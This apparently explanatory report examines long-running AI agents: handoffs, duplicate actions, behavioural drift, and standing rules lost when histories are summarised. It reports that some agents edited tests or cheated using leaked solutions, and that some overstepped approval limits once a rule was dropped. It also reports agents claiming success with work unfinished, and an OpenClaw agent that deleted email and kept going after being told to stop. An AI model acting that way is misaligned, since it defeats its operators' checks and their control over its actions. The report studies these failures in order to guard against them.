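| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

The savings in effort were large. The full log cut the number of events by 57 to 59%, and the two kinds of note cut it by 20 to 46%. All three cut the total text the successor had to process by 42 to 63%. The direction of the result held when KC and Budathoki repeated some takeovers three times and when they used other models as predecessors. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes.

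The effect on tasks solved was smaller and less consistent. The full log raised the solve rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, a statistically significant gain for all three successors. The notes produced a significant gain only for Devstral, the weakest of the three without help. The overall rates also overstate how well the successors completed unfinished work, because at 61 of the 181 handoff points the predecessor had already fixed the problem and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and nothing had broken, successors solved 14 to 24% of tasks with only the files and 24 to 28% with the best kind of handoff for each model.

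Handoffs saved the most work after a failed test. The files show that the predecessor changed a line of code, but not which test had failed or what the predecessor was trying to fix. Similarly, in the invoice agent's dispute, the ledger might show a withheld payment of $3,000, while the reason is in an email the supplier sent on day 27.

The study has no condition in which the original agent carried on, so it can't directly compare replacement with extension. A Qwen successor with the full log comes closest, since the original agent would have worked from the same history. Qwen successors given notes instead took 12 to 14 more events and solved one or two percentage points fewer tasks, a modest loss for jobs of this length. The full log also made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long, with a median of 87,000 characters.

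Structured notes performed about as well as free-form summaries, and the better format varied by task. The notes had fields for the changed files, the latest test and its result, remaining doubts, anything the successor might have to undo, and the recommended next step. In one task, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In another, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor using it failed, while the one with the summary and the one with the full log both succeeded. Some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation in the notes despite instructions to check important claims first. Fixed fields make a note easier to inspect, but an auditor would still need the log it summarizes.

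A successor may also fail to act on information it has. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested six models on 739 synthetic tasks in which the receiving model had to respect earlier decisions, use updated facts and take account of completed actions. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 45% of tasks when it received the most recent part of the history, and in 52% when it received a structured account of the same length. With the full history it reached 58%, the best result of any model. All six models met every requirement in more tasks with the structured account than with the recent history, although Kimi K2 met fewer requirements on average. The successor's first few actions therefore need checking even after a good handoff.

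An agent extended in place can also have to rediscover old work. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long tasks, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length did not fit the context budget. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history, so the agents repeated work they had completed, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. The run continued and still produced rewards, so an operator who looked only at activity might have mistaken the repetition for thoroughness.

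### Acts already done in the world

Repeating a payment is more serious than repeating a test, which wastes only a few minutes, because the supplier may be slow to return the money. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms it and the payment succeeds. Another model then takes over before the receipt is sent.

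If the successor starts again, it pays the invoice twice. If it sees the payment and reports success, the user never gets the receipt. It could also reconsider the choice of invoice and pay a different one. A valid way to continue, σ, has to meet three conditions at once:

$$\mathrm{Exec}(\sigma; s_t) \wedge \mathrm{Preserve}(\sigma; F_t) \wedge \mathrm{Complete}(\sigma; \mathcal{O}_t)$$

The successor's plan must be feasible from the current state *s*ₜ, in which INV-42 is already paid. It must preserve the fixed progress *F*ₜ, meaning the confirmed choice of invoice and the payment, and complete the open obligations 𝒪ₜ, which here means delivering the receipt.

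Many systems check each action just before the agent takes it. Such a check can block a second payment, but it cannot notice that the agent never proposes to send the receipt. Deng and colleagues therefore check the whole of the remaining work in advance, in three steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, a program draws up a contract from the original request, the history so far and the receipts for completed actions. The contract lists what is fixed and what is still owed, and the successor cannot change it.
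2. The successor plans all the remaining work, using a copy of the environment where one is available. The program links each planned action to the obligation it is meant to fulfil.
3. A checker rejects any plan that repeats a completed action or leaves an obligation uncovered. Only then can the successor act, and an obligation counts as fulfilled only when a real receipt confirms it.

The tests covered five sets of tasks in simulated services such as shops and airlines. A cheaper model started each task, and a stronger one took over when necessary. When GPT-5.4 mini handed over to GPT-5.5, the pair succeeded in 70.8% of tasks on average. GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 69.6%, at almost three times the cost. But a poor start still did harm. When Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to GPT-5.6 Sol, the pair did 5 points worse than Sol alone.

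The more useful comparison for an operator replacing an agent keeps the handoff points fixed and changes only the method. A plain takeover by GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.9% of tasks. Adding the contract raised this to 62.1%, planning all the remaining work raised it to 65.4%, and the final checks raised it to 70.8%. Of the 43 plans the checker rejected, 25 left an obligation uncovered. Omissions deserve at least as much attention as duplicate payments, even though nobody is alerted when an email isn't sent.

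The formal guarantee in *Do Not Restart* covers the user's full request only if the contract is complete. In an audit, the contracts captured 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the agents still had to make. Requests implied the other six without naming them, and in two of those cases the agent reported success with work still outstanding. If an action fails partway through, the method stops and does not undo earlier steps. The experiments tested only one handoff per task. For the invoice agent, the program would have to assemble the contract from a month of ledger entries and emails, including the promise to the packaging supplier.

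Receipts don't help when nobody knows whether an action succeeded. Suppose the invoice agent orders a transfer, the bank pays, and the agent's process crashes before the confirmation arrives. Durable execution is a common way to recover from such crashes. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains, the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the steps with recorded results and rebuilds the program's state from the record. An agent can therefore survive several restarts during a long wait.

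The transfer in this example has no recorded result, so the software cannot skip it. *Idempotency and retries*, AWS's documentation for its durable execution tools, describes two settings. The default, "at least once", runs an interrupted step again, so the supplier might receive two payments. The alternative, "at most once", records the start of the step before running it and reports an interruption instead of repeating the step. This setting applies to each attempt separately, so an automatic retry can still send the payment again unless the developer turns retries off.

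AWS describes the step as running exactly once when retries are off. "At most once" would be more accurate, because the process could crash after recording that the step had started but before contacting the bank. The supplier would then go unpaid until somebody noticed. With durable execution alone, the operator must choose between risking a double payment and risking a missed one.

An idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request, removes this choice where the outside service supports one. If the bank receives the same key twice, it carries out the payment once and returns the original result the second time. AWS advises creating the key inside a recorded step, because otherwise the program may generate a different key after a restart, and the bank would then treat the retry as a new payment.

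This mistake is easier to make with agents, because a model seldom writes the same request identically twice. Ding and colleagues point out that, after a restore, a slightly different request can count as a new one and repeat an irreversible payment. It is safer to derive the key from the invoice number and the instalment, and to store it in the task ledger. When one agent delegates work to another, AWS recommends passing on the original key or one derived from it in a fixed way. A successor also needs its predecessor's keys, so that requests it repeats are not treated as new.

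In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well agents cope with uncertain outcomes, using nine models and six simulated services over 25,930 runs. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. But when the original request was still in transit, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, creating a duplicate in 56% of runs. A successor would face the same uncertainty with no more evidence, although the study did not involve handoffs.

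Checking cannot fully prevent duplicate actions, because a failed request and one still on its way look the same until the delayed one takes effect. An agent that always retries failed requests will also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough, and the action will happen twice. Waiting helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Offering an idempotency key for every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent had left the key out at first or changed it for the retry.

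Some banks and suppliers don't accept such keys. In Li's tests, agents that had no way to check an action usually asked a person, and they caused fewer duplicates than agents that could check and trusted what they saw. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a predecessor's note could contain the same error. The operator should therefore compare the ledger with the bank's list of payments, including any still in progress, before giving the successor access to the bank.

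## How an agent's behaviour changes over a long run

Keeping the invoice agent in place past day 30 avoids a handover, but the agent may no longer work as it did on day 1. Engineers use the word "drift" for at least four kinds of unrequested change. An agent can change how it speaks, pursue a different goal, act on outdated facts or do worse work, and evidence of one of these changes is not evidence of the others.

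| What changes | In the invoice agent | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking | Formal emails to suppliers become chatty and opinionated | Ask copies of the agent the same questions at different points and score the tone of the answers |
| Goal pursued | It haggles over prices when its job is to pay correct bills | Compare its words or actions with those of a reference that has the original goal |
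| Facts acted on | It pays into a supplier's old account, although the new details are in its window | Ask questions whose right answer has changed, and count the outdated answers |
| Quality of work | It stops comparing bills with purchase orders | Give the same tasks to an agent in a long session and to one that starts fresh |

### Manner of speaking

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent's manner drifts, using 57 real work sessions from Claude Code and Codex donated by 29 people. Of these, 48 were software engineering, and most of the rest were research or manuscript writing. The longest session had 2,484 user turns.

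The researchers copied the conversation at a chosen point, asked the copy one unrelated question and then discarded it, because questioning the agent itself would have changed the session. They had 25 questions, but their main results use five about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A model tends to answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but after hours of debugging it may pick Python and praise it. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the usual manner of an assistant).

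A long context might change the answers whatever it contains, so the control was meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the session. The drift gap compares the two:

$$\Delta(t,\mathcal{M})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\left[\bar J^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p}-\bar J^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right]$$

Here *J̄* is the average score of model 𝓜 on question *p* at step *t*, and 𝒫 is the set of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

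The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on one representative session of 9,643 agent steps, and tested nearly all of the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the maker nor the type of model predicted the size of the gap, which ranged among Anthropic's models from −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Haiku. There was almost no gap on plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8. Newer models vary just as much. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

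The shift often came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Compaction made little difference. Across 169 compactions, the gap was on average 0.03 smaller afterwards.

Most of these tests showed the model a fixed amount of text, about 30,000 characters, which could hide an effect of length. When the researchers restored the full history, the gap changed by only 0.01 from the start of a session to its end, although the uncertainty was about ±0.18. Shuffled pieces of a session, or a session on an unrelated subject, caused about as much drift as the real history. The cause therefore seems to be text from work sessions in general, rather than an agent's particular history.

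All 23 models continued a session that Claude had produced. For other companies' models, the test measures how readily a model picks up another's manner, as a successor might when it reads its predecessor's log. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 with the original judge, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. The judges agreed more on which models drift most.

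In a test without a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to output one command with no introduction. Its answer late in the session was 13.8 times as long as its answer after filler. The test found no effect when the instruction fixed the exact output, such as a single word or a set piece of JSON (a structured data format). The invoice agent's emails might therefore grow longer while its payment orders, which follow a strict format, stay the same.

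The study measures changes in an agent's manner and provides no evidence of harmful intent. An agent's admission that it likes Python does not show that it is more likely to overpay a supplier or hide a mistake, and the researchers did not test for either. Even the answers to direct questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", drifted little.

The same history that changed the agents' manner also helped them use tools. At 25 points in the representative session, Ding, Yu and colleagues asked three models for the next tool call, giving each model either the recent history or an equally long extract from an unrelated session. They then scored how closely the call matched the recorded one. The real history raised the score by 0.15 to 0.22. If missing or unusable calls count as zero, the gain falls to between 0.07 and 0.14 and is statistically significant for only one model. For Sonnet 4.6,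 nearly all the benefit came at points where the agent was still doing the same type of task. A reset that restored the agent's manner would also remove the file paths and error messages that helped it choose tool calls.

### The goal pursued

A change of goal is more serious than a change of tone, but it is harder to measure because an agent can pursue the same goal in many ways. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, therefore compare a run with every run that would do the task properly. If *x*ᵢ is the agent's step *i* and *g*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the same step in proper run *j*, drift begins at step *d* when

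$$\exists j\;\forall i<d:\;x_i\equiv g_i^{(j)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall j'\;\exists i\ge d:\;x_i\not\equiv g_i^{(j')}$$

The agent's work matches at least one proper run up to step *d*, after which every proper run differs from it somewhere. The invoice agent can pay two bills in either order without drifting, but it has drifted if it haggles over prices the company has already agreed, because no proper run includes that. Experiments need a substitute for the full set of proper runs, since nobody could list every proper way to pay invoices for 90 days.

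Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used another model as the reference. At each turn *t*, they compared the probabilities *q*ₜ that the tested model assigned to possible next words with the probabilities *p*ₜ from GPT-4.1, which also had the original goal:

$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models would continue in exactly the same way. In one test, models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user kept asking for changes that broke the rules. In another, they played shop and airline customers who each had a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The divergence fluctuated around a certain level and did not keep climbing.

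Dongre and colleagues explain this with a simple equation:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

The term *g*ₜ is a systematic change that can lower a high divergence, *η*ₜ is random noise and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate where the divergence settles, the researchers fitted a straight line, *a* + *bD*ₜ, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. The fitted change is zero at *D*\* = −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the estimated settling level was 20.4.

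A negative *b* does not by itself show the restoring force they infer from it. If the divergence only varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be about −1. Three of their six estimates are within 0.05 of that number. The results still count against steady growth in divergence, but only over conversations of about eight to ten turns and with fairly small models that mostly played customers. The invoice agent passes ten turns within its first morning. The measure is also indirect, because a customer who asks for the same refund in different words counts as diverging.

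### Outdated facts

Suppose a supplier emails new bank details on day 29. The invoice agent reads the email, but the next day it pays into the old account, which it has seen in dozens of earlier messages. Better memory search would not have helped, because the new details were already in its context window. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this state drift.

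Their test, StateMemBench, consists of 234 invented conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance, and 322 questions about them. Some facts change during each conversation, and other facts may depend on them. If a budget falls, for example, a limit set at a tenth of the budget has to fall too. A program replays the changes to calculate the right answer and the answers an agent would give if it relied on a shortcut, such as trusting the value that came up most often. The researchers can then tell an outdated answer from one that is wrong for another reason. Some questions test for the opposite mistake, in which an agent discards a fact that still holds.

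With the whole conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly and gave the outdated answer to 64%. The best model tested this way, GPT-5.4 Nano, got 28% right. These are small or inexpensive models with their reasoning switched off, and the questions are designed to mislead, so errors should be much rarer in ordinary work. On an existing memory test with all the evidence in the prompt, DeepSeek failed only 36 of 306 questions. Judge models classified 16 of those failures as caused by outdated or incomplete facts, though people who labelled such failures chose that cause less often.

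These errors also occur in short runs. The shorter conversations in StateMemBench have about 3,000 tokens, fewer than the invoice agent reads for a single invoice. DeepSeek answered 13% of questions correctly on these and 17% on the longer conversations, although the two sets have different mixes of questions. Facts have more occasions to change during a long run.

### Quality of work

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) measured quality directly by giving agents the same tasks in two ways. Agents either started a fresh session for each task or worked through up to 40 tasks in a single session, keeping their conversation and files. The tasks came from GAIA2, which simulates a phone with email, contacts and a calendar, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent stayed in one session.

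| Model | Searching on the phone | Acting on the phone | Coding | Coding, larger window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 | −6.3 | −6.1 | −15.1 |

The first three columns are for a 200,000-token window, and the last is for a million-token window. The larger window let the agents keep nearly all their history without summarising it, but every model did worse with it. With a very small window of 32,000 tokens, even agents that started fresh on each phone task lost 2 to 12 points, because the harness had to keep summarising mid-task.

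An agent can become less consistent even when its average score barely changes. GPT-5.4's average on coding stayed about the same, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. Its failures were spread over more tasks, so an operator who has tested such an agent is less able to predict which tasks it will fail.

All three models also put in less effort, writing 20 to 60% fewer tokens per task. On the phone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the context window was full. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 skipped familiar files and lost almost no accuracy on coding, so less effort is not always a fault. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut back the most and made broad, hasty changes. It edited existing tests 542 times in long sessions, compared with 56 when it started fresh.

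Some shortcuts stay in use after the task they were made for. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Because the script stayed on disk, it was reused in later tasks, whether or not there were more contacts to find. Runs with scripts that stopped at a fixed number succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The two groups of runs may have involved different tasks, so the scripts may not explain the whole difference.

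An agent can also learn to cheat. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty setup left the correct solutions in a hidden part of the project's history. Agents in long sessions found them during the early tasks and were solving every problem by the third task. Agents that started fresh on each task never did this.

The test conditions favoured replacement, because every task was self-contained and the fresh agents needed no handover. Most of the invoice agent's bills are also self-contained, but the dispute over the damaged pallets is not. Even so, two of the three models gained little from starting fresh.

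### Whether longer runs drift more

A common argument for replacing agents has two steps: drift grows with the length of a run, and a fresh start removes it.

The evidence for the first step of the argument is mixed. Drift in manner appears early and then stays roughly level. Drift in goals shows no growth, but the evidence covers only a few turns, so we can infer little from it about a month of work. Outdated facts cause trouble even in short conversations. The best support for the argument comes from changes in the quality of agents' work, though the results depend on the model and on how much old text is in the context window. With the million-token window, agents cut their effort further towards the end of a session. On the phone tasks at 200,000 tokens, Froger and colleagues found no clear link between a task's position in the session and its result. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B,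 got worse as its coding sessions went on and almost stopped running tests.

The invoice agent's context window fills and empties every four days. If performance depends only on how much text is in the window, the agent should do about as well on day 88 as on day 8.

Its saved files are different, because mistakes there can pile up even if the agent never gets worse. Suppose it saves one faulty script or note for every 1,000 invoices it handles, and nobody corrects them. It handles 1,200 invoices in 30 days, so the chance that it has saved at least one by then is

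$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 70\%$$

By day 90 the chance is 97%. An operator who checks only whether the agent's error rate is rising would miss this.

The second step of the argument also fails here, because a new context window does not repair a faulty script. A successor that receives the script will stop at 130 contacts too. The operator has to check the files either way, and can do that without replacing the agent.

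### Repair in place

The smallest repair is a reminder, which Ding, Yu and colleagues inserted once into the session as an exchange of about 78 tokens. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences of its own, then gave an example of a brief, correctly formatted answer. In a test on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score for manner rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. The effect was still strong 100 messages later.

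This result is not very surprising, because the reminder almost gives away the answer to a question about the model's favourite language. Stating the same instruction twice, without the example, worked equally well. Exchanges in the same form about unrelated topics, such as converting units, raised the score to around 2, so part of the benefit comes from any short, orderly interruption. Repeating the session's original goal improved the model's manner much less, and the effect faded.

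Reminders had a modest effect on goal drift. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal to their simulated customers at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose by 16 to 27%. But the estimated level at which divergence settles rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. An operator should therefore remind the agent of the specific behaviour that has slipped and then check that it has returned.

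Agents need a better record of which facts are outdated. Fan and colleagues built StateMem, a memory system that marks a fact as replaced when a new one arrives and flags everything that depended on the old one. With DeepSeek, StateMem answered 36% of the StateMemBench questions correctly, compared with 21% for the best alternative using the same model. Most of the gain came from marking replaced facts. The researchers designed the test and the system around the same kinds of error, so the improvement would probably be smaller on other tests.

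They also tried a version that needs no new memory system. Before answering, the model writes down each relevant value, every change to it and the value that now applies. This raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six existing memory and search systems. An equally long note without that structure produced part of this gain, and the structure added another 15 to 32 points. Before each payment, the invoice agent could similarly list every change to the supplier's bank details and the email that announced it.

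For some faults the operator can return the agent to its last sound step. El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small model to do this for a larger agent:

1. Start from the step where another program suspects that drift began, and work backwards until several steps in a row fit the task.
2. List any changes the agent made to outside systems during the drift.
3. Use those systems' documentation to judge which changes are reversible.
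4. If the agent only read information, return the conversation to the point before the drift. If it changed anything, report the case to a person.

They tested the method on 40 tasks in AppWorld, with GPT-4o as the main agent, and caused the drift themselves by inserting a malicious instruction. The agent reached none of the task goals without recovery and 27.5% with it, compared with 35.3% when there was no drift.

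Sometimes the cause of the drift remains after the return, as when a malicious email is still in the mailbox, so the method adds a warning for the agent. With the warning, GPT-4o scored 35.0%, against 42.5% without drift. The weaker GPT-4o mini often failed to use the warning and scored only 7.5%, against 20.0% without drift.

These experiments are easier than real work, because the drift had a definite starting point and the method was given a hint about where it was. Drift in manner can be present from the first few steps, which leaves no sound step to return to. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a way to look for such changes in ordinary traffic. Their measure estimates how much each message helps predict the next, beyond what can be predicted from the message before it. They have not yet tested whether it detects real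 faults or how often it would raise false alarms.

An operator can run a simpler test with methods from the other studies. Each week, they could copy the invoice agent's session, disconnect the copy from the bank and give it the same 20 test invoices, some with deliberate errors. A fresh agent would get the same set. If the copy misses errors that the fresh agent catches, the operator knows roughly when the decline began and which check the agent has stopped making.

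Developers can also train models for long sessions. Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B on phone tasks that followed a long earlier history. Before this training, staying in one session lowered the model's score on coding tasks by 20.2 percentage points. Afterwards the drop was 6.0 points, even though the training included no coding tasks. Training on the same phone tasks one at a time left the drop at 21.9 points. Most operators cannot retrain the models they use, so this is a reason for them to ask how a model performs in long sessions before choosing it.

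Returning an agent to an earlier point in its conversation becomes less useful the later the operator notices a fault. Suppose the operator discovers on day 30 that the invoice agent stopped checking purchase orders on day 21. Returning the conversation to day 20 would restore an agent that checks them, but the conversation would no longer include the payments, promises and emails of the past ten days. The agent would have to get that information from the ledger and somebody's notes, much as a successor would.

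## Whether standing rules survive summarising

An agent can also break a rule while its manner, goal and quality of work stay the same. This happens when compaction replaces the text the model read on day 1 with a summary that omits the rule.

### How a rule disappears

Suppose the operator gave the invoice agent its approval rule in the first message of the run. On day 2 a bill for $7,200 arrives, so the agent asks a manager, who approves it. At the end of day 4 the harness prompts the model for a summary. The model writes that it has handled 160 invoices, that nine are waiting for purchase orders, and that it paid the $7,200 bill with the manager's approval. The summary is accurate and useful, but it leaves out the approval rule. On day 5 a bill for $8,400 arrives and matches its purchase order, and the agent pays it without asking anyone.

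The rule was in old text, far from the current work. The model's summary kept what was needed for the next steps but left out the rule, and the model then decided about the new bill from the summary alone. Summarising prompts encourage this kind of omission. In the testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the default prompt mainly covers the task overview, current state, important discoveries and next steps. An approval rule fits none of these categories, and no step depends on it until a large bill arrives.

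A summary can also keep a rule but drop its details. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) argues that summaries lose exact numbers and exceptions to rules first. The approval rule might become "get approval for large payments", and the agent would have to guess whether $5,200 is large.

The agent cannot work out from the summary what is missing. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on running agents with very long histories, points out that if *C* is a lossy form of compaction, there can be two histories with

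$$C(H_1)=C(H_2),\qquad H_1\neq H_2$$

The invoice agent could have spent the same first four days at a company with no approval rule, where it happened to consult a manager about one bill. If that history and the original one lead to the same summary, the model is equally likely to pay the $8,400 bill in either case, however careful it is. In the original case, the session log still contains the rule, but the agent has no reason to look there.

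### What agents do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect on seven models in 1,323 runs. Each of the nine tasks began with a rule, such as a ban on emails to outsiders or a $100 limit on purchases. The agent then did some ordinary work, and finally received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden effect. The quantity of interest is

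$$\Delta = v(M,[C(H);r])-v(M,[H;r])$$

where *v* is the probability that model *M* breaks the rule when it receives request *r*, after either the summary *C*(*H*) or the full history *H*.

With the full history, no model broke its rule. After the history was summarised once, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. A judge model checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary contained it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. The 38% is well below 100% because agents often decline these requests anyway. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs.

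Violations of five rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and mostly follow them without a reminder. But paying an $8,400 bill is a violation only because this company wants a person to review it first. In the spending-limit task, which is the closest to the invoice agent's situation, violations rose by 43 points. An operator who tests a long-running agent only with obviously dangerous requests would miss most of this increase.

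To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, the model never broke it. The model also never broke it when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to show whether a model follows a rule less reliably in a window holding 800,000 tokens.

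Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Writer of the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the summariser and the acting model affect how often rules are violated, but the summariser matters more. In the table, the average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across acting models. The table therefore doesn't support Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failure and the acting model doesn't. GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main experiment largely because it had been reading its own summaries, so an operator who saves money by having a cheaper model write the summaries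 should test the two models together.

The effect also depended on where the rule came from. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness kept out of compaction. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when the agent had read it through a tool. Moving the approval rule from the operator's first message to a preserved system message would remove this risk. Some services preserve that message automatically, including xAI's, according to the company's *Advanced API Usage*.

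### How often summaries drop rules

The 30% in *Governance Decay* is a poor forecast for the invoice agent, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The invoice agent's summary could be thousands of words long.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used longer histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and inserted one of 15 user instructions into each. The summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Instructions near the end of the history usually survived more often than those in the first message, where operators tend to put standing rules. Introducing the instruction as "an important constraint" helped, but for one summariser it only raised the share kept from 9% to 22%.

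A current agent on one continuous job would probably do better than these rates suggest. Most of the summarisers were small open models, and many of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from 100 conversations ago as out of date.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. Users gave 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can tell from its files what it is building, but not that it should have asked somebody first. The approval rule concerns how to work, so about one in three is a more reasonable guess than five in six for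 the chance that the invoice agent loses it at the first compaction.

The same researchers gave agents three rules against cheating on software tasks. Although they explicitly asked in the summarising prompt for constraints that should persist, the average first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the average tenth left out 1.93. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

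After ten compactions, 36% of the rules were left, compared with the 3% that would be left if every compaction removed the same share of the remaining rules. Either some models keep rules reliably while others lose them immediately, or a rule that gets into one summary is more likely to get into the next. In both cases the operator can learn a lot from the first summary, so the invoice agent's summary from day 4 is the most important one to read closely.

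Salle and colleagues could not show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because the cheating they saw began before the first compaction. A model that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by controlling what the summary contained. They gave five models four business tasks, one of which was to prepare a purchase without placing a binding order. Agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full history or a summary that included the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of all runs and 80% of the purchasing runs.

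Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the rules and chose tasks where violations were common, so these figures show what can happen when rules are lost, but not how often they are lost. In a larger set of runs on six other tasks, agents that still had the rules in view broke them 9% of the time when they had the chance. There were no violations in the 600 runs where the forbidden action was unavailable, which is a reason to have the bank enforce the limit too.

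### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run on a user's own computer. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explains that she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that during the compaction "it lost my original instruction." She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

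Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts rely on Yue, as does the explanation that compaction was the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested her setup files might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop three times in three minutes. It is a plausible cause of the first deletions, but nobody has published a log that would confirm it.

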